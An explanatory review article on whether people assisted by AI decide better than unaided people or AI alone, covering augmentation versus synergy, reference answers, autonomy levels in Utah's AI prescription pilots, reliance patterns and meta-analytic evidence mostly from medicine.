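# Why people assisted by AI often decide worse than AI alone, and why high-stakes decisions are still left to people

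## What is being compared, and what makes a decision high-stakes

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person decides after seeing an AI system's output. For example, a radiologist may read a scan on which software has marked a suspicious area, or a judge may see a computed risk score before setting bail. Researchers study whether people decide better with this help than without it, and whether they decide better than the AI would alone. If they don't do better than the AI alone, the reason for keeping a person involved has to be something other than accuracy, such as the need for someone to weigh what matters to the patient or family, or to answer for the result.

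Researchers compare decisions made by an unaided person, by a person assisted by AI, and by AI alone. For example, a dermatologist might have to decide whether a dark, uneven mole is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. She is unaided if she decides from her own examination, and assisted if she also sees how an AI has classified a photograph of the mole before she decides. The AI decides alone if its classification determines whether the patient goes home or has surgery.

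Suppose 100 patients have such moles, and a biopsy later shows which of them had melanoma. The dermatologist diagnoses 75 correctly on her own and 82 when she sees the AI's answer. The AI alone diagnoses 88 correctly. The AI has helped her, but six more patients would have had a correct diagnosis if the AI had decided alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the two outcomes separate names. Augmentation means that the assisted person does better than the unaided person. Synergy means that the assisted person does better than both the unaided person and the AI alone. The dermatologist's 82 is augmentation without synergy; she would need at least 89 for synergy. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write the same thing in symbols. Let X be the truth about a case, H the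 person's own judgment, A the AI's and F the final decision. Augmentation is then

Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X),

and synergy requires in addition that

Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

Synergy means that a person and an AI together outperform whichever of them does better alone. When the person is better than the AI, any augmentation, meaning an improvement over the person alone, is also synergy. Augmentation can therefore occur without synergy only when the AI is better. Many papers call synergy "complementarity".

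Which comparison matters depends on the alternatives. Vaccaro and colleagues say augmentation is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the only alternative is the unaided person. Where automation is possible, people who praise a human-AI team usually assume that it beats both the person and the AI, because otherwise one could just use the better of the two. An experiment can show synergy only if it also tests the AI alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, notes that some outcomes, such as how much a person learns, have no meaningful AI-alone score, so a gain over the unaided person shows only augmentation.

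### Reference answers

All of these scores depend on a reference answer, the answer that researchers treat as correct. For the mole, it comes from a pathologist who examines the removed tissue under a microscope. Researchers can then score decisions by counting matches, but choosing a plain count means treating a missed melanoma and a needless operation as equally bad. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define synergy more generally through a loss, a number that expresses how bad each error is. Whoever sets the losses therefore decides how many needless operations are as bad as one missed cancer. The team achieves synergy if its total loss is lower than that of either member alone.

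Ferrario and colleagues point out two limits of any such score. It can be calculated only once the correct answers are known, so it cannot help the dermatologist decide whether to believe the AI about the patient in front of her. It also measures the team only relative to its members. A team that is right 60 times in 100 achieves synergy if its members working alone are right 55 and 58 times, even though no patient would want a team that is wrong so often.

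Few reference answers are as reliable as a biopsy. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, lists expert consensus, adjudication panels and long-term follow-up among the other sources, and warns that imperfect tests and disagreement between experts can distort the result. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, shows how the procedure for setting the reference answer can affect the result. Where the radiologist's report and the AI agreed, the researchers took the shared answer as correct. Where they disagreed, two more readers reviewed the images along with the report and the AI's output, and a third specialist settled any remaining disagreements. Labelling a large number of scans this way takes less expert time, but if the radiologist and the AI both miss a clot, both are counted as correct.

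Full reporting does not solve the problem. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that detects inflammation at the root of a tooth, notes that under the reporting guidelines, researchers should describe how they obtained their labels but need not say whether they obtained them independently of the image the AI is tested on. For some diseases, doctors disagree about the standard itself. Surgery has been the traditional standard for diagnosing endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, but *The problem with the 'truth'* argues that because of surgery's known limitations, developers have a real choice about what to teach an AI to reproduce.

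In all these examples there is a fact about the patient to find, however hard that is. Other decisions also depend on values. For example, a woman has lain unconscious on a ventilator for three weeks after a stroke, and her doctors and family must decide whether to continue. Part of the decision is a forecast of whether she would wake and speak again. Even that forecast can't always be checked, because if the doctors withdraw the ventilator she dies, and nobody learns whether she would have recovered. But even if everyone agreed that she had one chance in ten of waking, with severe disabilities, whether to continue would still depend on what she would have wanted and on how one weighs a longer life against suffering, so no later test could show whether the decision was right.

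A caseworker deciding whether to remove a child from home is in a similar position. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of a child-welfare agency, describes a gap between the outcome that decision-makers care about and the proxy, or measurable stand-in, that an algorithm predicts. For example, an agency's records might show which children later entered foster care, but not which of them would have been safe at home. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) adds that a person's life can stabilise and become unstable again several times, which makes it hard to say what counts as a successful intervention.

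Researchers can still compute an accuracy score for decisions like these by picking one measurable outcome or asking a panel to vote. The score then measures agreement with that outcome or panel. An AI that matches a panel of ethicists 90 times in 100 has shown that it can predict the panel's votes.

### High stakes, conflicts of value and legal claims

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can do serious or irreversible harm. A decision is ethically charged when values conflict, so that well-informed people could want different outcomes. It is legally sensitive when someone has rights in it and someone must answer for it. People often use "high-stakes" loosely for any decision they would not want to leave to a machine, but it helps to keep these three properties separate.

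Removing a child from home has all of these properties. The harm is partly irreversible. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (2022) describes a chain of decisions in which nobody can undo the earlier steps once a child has entered foster care, even with much better information. The child's safety conflicts with the family's claim to stay together. Parents and child both have legal rights, and a public agency has to justify what it did.

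But a decision can have one of these properties without the others. Reading an emergency scan for a clot in the lungs is very high-stakes, yet hardly anyone disputes what the reader should be aiming for. A nurse deciding whether to correct a resident with dementia who believes her dead husband is at work faces a real conflict between honesty and kindness, though either choice would do little harm and no one is likely to sue. A parking fine involves little money, but the driver has a right to contest it and an authority has to defend it. Evidence that an AI reads scans well is therefore poor evidence about whether it should decide on life support, because although a patient may die in either case, only the scan reading can be checked against a reference answer.

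### From advice to autonomy

Many arrangements fall between a doctor who may glance at an AI's suggestion and an AI that acts by itself, and engineers have been ranking them for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks systems by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver does not see every case, because the AI asks for permission only when it fails or reaches a risky step.

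For single decisions about patients or citizens, the important line runs between approval before a decision takes effect and checking afterwards. With a human in the loop, a person must approve, or can change, each decision before it takes effect. An autonomous AI is one whose output takes effect in the individual case without a person approving it first, even if someone reviews a sample later. (The law has its own test for a "solely automated" decision, and it does not always follow this line.)

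Utah has been moving AI systems along this range in stages, under a program that lets the state temporarily waive particular regulations. In one pilot, AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing to the state's medical board, describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, clinicians check random samples. The letter uses "semi-autonomously" only for the third phase, but the AI already issues renewals without prior approval in the second, so a patient can have the drug before a clinician reviews the renewal.

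A second pilot, run by Nolla Health, follows the same sequence for first-time prescriptions of acne creams. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 patients in the next stage, a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the same stages but more frequent checks, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The company chose acne because it is well understood and low-risk. In the terms above, the decision is legally sensitive because the law restricts who may prescribe, but it is not high-stakes or much of a moral dilemma.

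Moving from one stage to the next requires, among other things, 95% agreement with physicians, so the physicians' judgments are treated as the correct answers. This is a reasonable safety test, but an AI that was better than the physicians would be marked down for every case where it was right and they were wrong.

Official terms do not always match the ones researchers use. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the code set that describes medical services in the United States, sorts medical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Software counts as "augmentative" if it produces something like a risk score, even if doctors perform no better with it. "Autonomous" covers three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a physician must accept or reject it, which is an ordinary human-in-the-loop arrangement. Level II is a borderline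 case, because the action goes ahead unless a physician stops it in time. The software starts treatment automatically only at Level III, where physicians oversee its performance and can intervene.

A person in the loop also may not pay attention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of its approver level. A physician who signs renewals without reading them satisfies the formal definition, but the AI is in effect making the decisions.

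### Terms of reliance

What an assisted person does with the AI's answer is called reliance. Suppose that the dermatologist wrote down a first answer for each of her 100 patients before she saw the AI's, and that these first answers were as good as her unaided ones. Her 82 correct decisions could then have come about like this:

| Her first answer | AI's answer | Her final answer | Patients | What happened |
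|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 68 | agreement |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 5 | agreement |
| wrong | right | right | 11 | she followed good advice |
| wrong | right | wrong | 9 | under-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 3 | she resisted bad advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 | over-reliance |

Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Without either, she would have been right about 95 patients, compared with the AI's 88. The 73 cases in which her first answer matched the AI's don't help in judging her reliance because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. Researchers use these terms differently. Campagner and colleagues, for example, would classify the 11 cases in which she was wrong and let the AI correct her as "beneficial over-reliance".

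Over-reliance is judged by the outcome, so it need not mean that she was careless. If the AI is right more often than she is, following it can be sensible even though it is sometimes wrong. Automation bias is a person's tendency to favour the machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, such as a mole that has visibly changed since her last examination. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, describes it as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be enabled to stay aware of it.

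Trust is an attitude, and reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) centre their review of how researchers measure the two, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, on this distinction. A doctor may distrust a program and follow it anyway because the waiting room is full. Still, Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation*, a standard work on the subject, that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the AI's reliability on the case at hand. A dermatologist with calibrated trust would trust the AI on common moles but doubt it about a dark streak under a fingernail if she knew that its training data included few such cases.

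Role clarity means that it is settled who judges first, who decides, and who is accountable for the result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) settles part of this for prescription renewals by making the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system and letting harmed patients keep their legal remedies against it. The dermatologist lacks this clarity if her hospital tells her to use her own judgment, asks her to justify every disagreement with the AI, and has never decided who is accountable for a melanoma that both of them missed. Philosophers also worry about a responsibility gap, in which a machine made the decision and no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

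## What pooled experiments show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many separate experiments into one estimate. The central one on this subject is by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept only those that measured how well people alone, the AI alone and people assisted by the AI did the same task. Their first search returned 5,126 papers. The 74 papers that qualified described 106 experiments, which supplied 370 effect sizes because many of them tried several versions of the AI's help or measured performance in several ways.

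Each effect size is a Hedges' g, which puts results from different tasks on a common scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, with a small correction for experiments that have few participants. For example, if unaided dermatologists correctly diagnose an average of 75 moles in 100, assisted dermatologists average 81, and the standard deviation is 10, g is 6 divided by 10, or 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Because g depends on how much scores vary, it does not correspond to a fixed number of extra correct diagnoses. With a standard deviation of 5, the same six extra correct diagnoses would give a g of 1.2.

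Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation on average, but not synergy:

| Who did better alone | Effect sizes | Assisted person compared with unaided person | Assisted person compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| The AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| The person | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall gain from assistance runs from 0.53 to 0.74, and for the overall shortfall from −0.39 to −0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. (In the bottom row both columns make the same comparison, because the unaided person is the better of the two. The figures differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models.)

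The −0.23 compares assisted people with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In a third of cases that was the person, so the figure does not mean that assisted people generally did worse than the AI. Across all the experiments, they scored somewhat higher than the AI alone, with a g of 0.30, although the interval from −0.03 to 0.62 includes zero. On average, they did worse than the AI only where the AI alone was better than the unaided person, which is also where the AI helped them most.

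Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for three tasks. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time unaided and 69% with the AI's help, four points below the 73% the AI scored alone. In another, classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time. Unaided people did better, at 81%, and the AI's help still raised their accuracy to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but the pooled data cannot test this hypothesis.

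### Variation between experiments

The results behind these averages vary very widely. Vaccaro and colleagues report an I² of 97.7% for synergy, which means that nearly all the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance in who took part. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, almost five times the average shortfall. Of the 315 effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive, meaning that the assisted people beat both the unaided people and the AI. The average of −0.23 is therefore little help on its own in predicting how a particular hospital's doctors will do with a particular program.

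The results vary partly by type of task. In 336 of the 370 comparisons, people chose between options or gave a number, and the assisted person did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.27. In the other 34, people created something, such as a text or an image, and the assisted person did better by 0.19. That gain can't be distinguished from zero (the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work combines inspiration, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually had the final choice.

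The difference between creation and decision tasks may partly reflect whether people or AI were better at them. Assisted people beat the AI alone by 1.07 in creation tasks, compared with 0.22 in decision tasks, so the AI of the time was probably poor at creating things by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor in a separate regression, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. The synergy estimate also rose over time, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, but this may be only because the later papers tested tasks at which people had more to contribute.

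Explanations and confidence displays, which designers had hoped would help, made no measurable difference. The estimate for synergy was −0.25 with an explanation of the AI's answer and −0.21 without one. It was −0.12 when people could see how confident the AI was and −0.29 when they could not, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The estimate was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers should put less effort into explanations and confidence displays and more into working out who does which part of the task.

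Only three experiments assigned parts of the work in advance. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. In one of the three, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it used to assess a patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. The AI's assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI without their feedback. In another, an AI estimated how likely a person was to classify each image correctly, classified the image itself if it was more confident in its own answer, and otherwise passed it to the person. Together they classified 84% of the images correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people had written by themselves. Three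 experiments are too few to establish a general benefit. The image experiment also raised accuracy by letting the AI decide some cases with no person involved, which a rule requiring a human in the loop forbids.

### Old AI and rare errors

The experiments used no AI newer than mid-2023, and some used simple statistical models or answers that the researchers had made up to simulate an AI. If today's systems beat unaided people at more tasks, more decisions belong in the row of the table where the AI is better alone. For those decisions, assisted people would likely do much better than unaided people but, on average, worse than the AI alone. This is an extrapolation, and people may handle advice from a modern system differently, for example when they can question it about its reasons.

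Publication bias could also distort the averages, since journals may prefer studies in which the AI helped. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this for synergy, but they did find signs of it for augmentation and did not correct for them, so the true benefit of assistance may be smaller than 0.64. The shortfall against the better of the human or AI alone changed little when they left out any single effect size, experiment or paper, staying between −0.28 and −0.19.

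A referee raised a more basic objection in a report published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that institutions insist on a person in high-stakes decisions because they fear rare, severe errors, which average performance does not capture. Suppose an AI reading 1,000 head scans makes 20 mistakes, including 5 missed brain haemorrhages. A radiologist using the AI makes 30 mistakes but misses only one haemorrhage. Her accuracy is lower, 97% instead of 98%. But if a missed haemorrhage counts as ten ordinary errors, the AI's mistakes total 65 and hers 39. In the published paper, Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point and recommend measures that weight errors by their severity. The referee's argument depends on people actually catching the AI's worst mistakes, which average accuracy does not measure.

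### Whether participants could learn

Another objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to do well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded what opportunities participants had to learn. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and were never told the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies provided them during the main task. People who never see the correct answers have a hard time learning which kinds of case the AI gets wrong.

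Berger and colleagues then compared the 98 effect sizes from conditions with such feedback with the 272 from conditions without it. Their measure is again the g for synergy, but their statistical method is Bayesian, and the ranges are 95% credible intervals:

| Condition | Synergy (g) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanation, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
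| Explanation and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The overall difference between conditions with and without feedback, 0.34, is tentative because its interval, −0.01 to 0.69, includes zero. The evidence is stronger among studies that gave explanations, where the difference was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94) and the data were about 21 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not. In studies without explanations, feedback had no detectable effect. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. If so, the original meta-analysis found no effect of explanations because it averaged over two opposite effects.

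This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues added each of the factors from the original meta-analysis to their model in turn, and the direction of the result did not change, but this check cannot rule out the influence of unrecorded factors. The estimate for combining explanation and feedback rests on just 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. On the other hand, most studies reported only average scores over all the cases, which would hide any improvement from the first case to the last. In the three studies where the researchers could examine individual answers in sequence, people increasingly sided with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

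Even if feedback helps in the laboratory, people who make high-stakes decisions often get little of it. The experiments that gave feedback used tasks such as predicting basketball results, screening baggage and sorting recyclables, where the researchers could reveal the answer at once. A dermatologist gets a biopsy result for the moles she removes but often not for the ones she leaves alone. Doctors who withdraw a ventilator never learn whether the patient would have woken. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder.

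### Whether the task had a best answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if a perfectly rational person, given only the information the participants had, could have worked out the best response.

Such a person needs to know how the information on the screen relates to the truth, and how the researchers will score each answer. From the first she forms a belief q(θ), the probability of each possible truth θ. If S(a, θ) is the score for answer a when the truth is θ, the best response is the answer that maximises

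Σ q(θ) · S(a, θ),

the expected score, summed over all possible truths.

Suppose an AI labels a hotel review as fake. Half of all the reviews are fake, and the AI is right 73% of the time about both fake and genuine ones. A participant who can't tell anything from the text should put the probability that this review is fake at 73%. If she loses one point for every mistake, her best answer is "fake", which has an expected loss of 0.27 points, compared with 0.73 for "genuine". But suppose she thinks accusing an honest reviewer is four times as bad as letting a fake review through. Answering "fake" now has an expected loss of 4 × 0.27, or 1.08 points, so she should answer "genuine" and reject the AI's advice. Researchers who count correct answers would record this as under-reliance whenever the review turned out to be fake. If they never told her how they would score her, she may have correctly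 solved a different problem from theirs.

Hullman and colleagues applied the test to 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers had drawn conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information in at least one condition. Berger and colleagues point out that some of the studies in the meta-analysis are open to this objection. They also found that, for 141 of the 370 effect sizes, the papers did not report whether participants had any incentive to do well.

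The objection casts more doubt on explanations of the shortfall than on the shortfall itself. In the hotel experiment, assisted people were right less often than the AI, whatever they took their task to be, and someone who needs fake reviews removed can act on that. But the result does not show that the participants were irrational, or that better instructions would have left the gap unchanged. Doctors' goals can be just as unclear if a hospital installs an AI without telling them how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer.

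### Newer reviews, mostly of medicine

More recent syntheses cover more studies, but few of them address the same question. In a doctoral thesis, *How Do Machines Win and How Do Humans Matter?*, Jiang (2025) pooled 170 studies with 63,376 participants and found that collaboration between people and AI reliably improved behavioural outcomes. But the studies concern how consumers respond to human, AI and mixed agents in marketing and services, so they are not evidence about whether a diagnosis or a bail decision is right.

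*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 121, or 86%, had positive results. Strong and colleagues counted a study as positive if it did well on whatever outcome its researchers had chosen, which could be speed or users' acceptance of the tool, and they warn against reading the 86% as a pooled effect. Fifty-four of the studies never compared the performance of assisted and unaided people. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that did, only the 36 that also reported how the AI performed alone could have shown synergy. The 86% is consistent with the meta-analysis, because one would expect a high rate of positive results if augmentation is common, whether or not synergy is.

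The medical studies are divided on explanations. Of 53 that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty, Strong and colleagues counted 38 in which these made the AI's output easier to interpret and improved diagnosis. They also counted 22, including some of the same studies, in which the format mattered. Some formats added mental effort or led clinicians to rely too much on the AI.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, circulated by the health-information network HIFA, describes an analysis of data from 52 clinical studies. AI improved clinicians' performance, but synergy was rare, as in the meta-analysis. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they first judged the case themselves, which counts against a blanket rule that the person should judge first.

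There is much less pooled evidence on clinicians assisted by large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians working with and without such a model, and found ten that qualified. They could combine only two for diagnostic accuracy. Assisted clinicians were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to show whether the models helped. Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points, but the researchers estimate that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Assistance did not save time overall. It improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at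 roughly 26 to 36%. In studies that also tested the model alone, assisted clinicians did not always outperform it.

In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. The models being studied did better than people in only 33% of 1,046 head-to-head comparisons. The result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. Most of the 4,609 studies used exam questions or simulated cases. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomized trials, in which researchers assign participants to groups by chance and then follow what happens.

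If people are better at most clinical tasks, the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that assistance should produce synergy, and there would be little reason to let the AI decide alone. But the 33% share of wins gives a 2022 chatbot the same weight as a 2025 model, and nearly two thirds of the models Chen and colleagues counted came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Models have improved a great deal since, so the share is probably too low for the systems a hospital could choose in late 2026.

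## Why an assisted person can land between the unaided person and the AI

When a person and an AI give the same answer, the person rarely has a reason to change it, so advice matters mostly where they disagree. Switching to the AI's answer corrects her mistake when only the AI is right, but introduces one when only she is right. If she corrects more mistakes than she introduces, she does better than she would unaided. But she may still reject so much correct advice that she is less accurate than the AI.

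### Gains and losses from disagreement

Suppose she answers a set of yes-or-no questions, sees the AI's answers and then makes her final decisions. Let

- a be the share of cases in which only the AI is right,
- b the share in which only the person is right,
- r the share of a in which she adopts the AI's answer, and
- k the share of b in which she keeps her own.

If both are right in a share c of the cases, her unaided accuracy is c + b and the AI's is c + a. If she never changes an answer the AI agrees with, her assisted accuracy is c + ar + bk. Subtracting gives

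assisted − unaided = ar − b(1 − k)

assisted − AI = bk − a(1 − r).

For the dermatologist with 100 patients, the first formula gives 11 − 4, or 7 more correct diagnoses than she made unaided, and the second gives 3 − 9, or 6 fewer than the AI.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated these quantities from ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. On average the AI was right in 77% of cases. Only the AI was right in 21%, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those. Only the person was right in 13%, and people kept their answer in 80% of those. Both were therefore right in 77 − 21 = 56% of cases, and the three accuracies are:

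| Arrangement | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 56 + 13 | 69% |
| Assisted person | 56 + 0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13 | 73.5% |
| AI alone | 56 + 21 | 77% |

These are rounded averages over ten very different datasets, in which the AI's accuracy ranged from 52% to 87%, so the result illustrates the mechanism and does not describe any one task. In four of the datasets, different people judged the cases with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how often people changed their minds by comparing the groups.

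To do better than the AI alone, people would have had to adopt more than about 50% of the answers that only the AI had right, while still keeping 80% of their own right answers. Even if they had kept all of their own right answers, they would still have fallen short of the AI, because they would have gained 13 points over it and lost almost 14 by rejecting its good advice.

But someone who becomes readier to take advice will usually take more bad advice too. Berger and colleagues therefore separate people's general readiness to accept advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. They measure the ability as

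d′ = z(r) − z(1 − k),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that people adopt right and wrong advice equally often. The averages above give a d′ of only about 0.4. Under this model, people with that ability would do best by adopting about 91% of the AI's right answers and 82% of its wrong ones. They would then be right about 77.5% of the time, half a point better than the AI, and would hardly ever overrule it.

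### A better AI leaves less to correct

A person who always chose correctly between her own answer and the AI's would be right in b more cases than the AI. So b is the most she can add by choosing between the two answers, and it tends to shrink as the AI improves. The table keeps people at 69% unaided, with the same r and k as before. Its first row repeats the averages, and the other two are invented:

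| AI alone | Only the person right (b) | Only the AI right (a) | Assisted person | r needed for synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 13% | 21% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 4% | 25% | 76.7% | 87% |
| 95% | 1% | 27% | 78.0% | 97% |

Assisted people get better as the AI does, but they fall further behind it. In the last row, they would have to accept nearly all of the AI's good advice and still recognise most of its rare mistakes.

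*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls b the "opportunity" and a the "risk". A program that sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the AI improves on the AI alone only if it sends more cases from the opportunity than from the risk. Assistance can also shrink the opportunity. If people who see AI output become more accurate where the AI is right and less accurate where it is wrong, their average accuracy may not change, but they will catch fewer of its errors.

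Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a small b with a more recent model. They gave GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and more than 420 online participants questions that tested knowledge, reading of long documents and detection of deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The AI was wrong and people were right in only 8.9% of cases, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have reached about 78%. Using confidence to decide who should answer reached 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Specialists would probably have caught more of the AI's errors, but the strongest models of late 2026 would also have made fewer.

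The overlap between what the person and the AI know also matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who makes imperfect use of an AI that shares some of her information. If less than half of the information overlaps, synergy is possible with any AI that isn't capable enough to do better alone. With more overlap, a weak AI does more harm than good, so synergy is limited to a middle range of AI capability, which narrows as the overlap grows.

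### Eight reliance patterns and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues sort every case by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. This gives eight "reliance patterns". The last column shows how often each occurred when radiologists diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans:

| First answer | AI | Final decision | Pattern | Knee scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
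| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 82 |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
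| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 947 |

The paper then defines two conditions. "Human Correction" holds when the person is right in most cases where the final decision follows the person against the AI, or bk > a(1 − r). "Algorithmic Correction" holds when the AI is right in most cases where the decision follows the AI against the person, or ar > b(1 − k). The paper proves that, if the person and the AI never change an answer they agree on, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI alone is more accurate than the person alone, Human Correction is enough, because an assisted person who beats the AI also beats the unaided person. The radiologists did not meet this condition, since they overruled the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times.

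Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical studies in which clinicians judged each case before seeing the AI's answer. The values of r and k below follow from the published counts:

| Study | Unaided | AI alone | Assisted | r | k | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% | no |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% | no |
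| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% | no |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% | no |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% | yes |
| Colonoscopy, bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% | yes |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% | yes |

Synergy appeared only in the three studies where clinicians were better than the AI alone, the same split as in the meta-analysis. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI advantage hinders synergy by making people try less to correct the AI.

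The counts better fit the explanation that clinicians in the four studies without synergy fell short of the AI because they overruled it too often. They kept 85 to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, a higher share than in two of the three studies with synergy, but they adopted only 16 to 41% of the answers that the AI alone had right. A strong AI still makes synergy harder, because a (the share of cases that only the AI gets right) exceeds b (the share that only the unaided person gets right) by exactly the difference in their accuracy. All four studies also used a simulated AI, and clinicians who had committed themselves to an answer may have been reluctant to change it.

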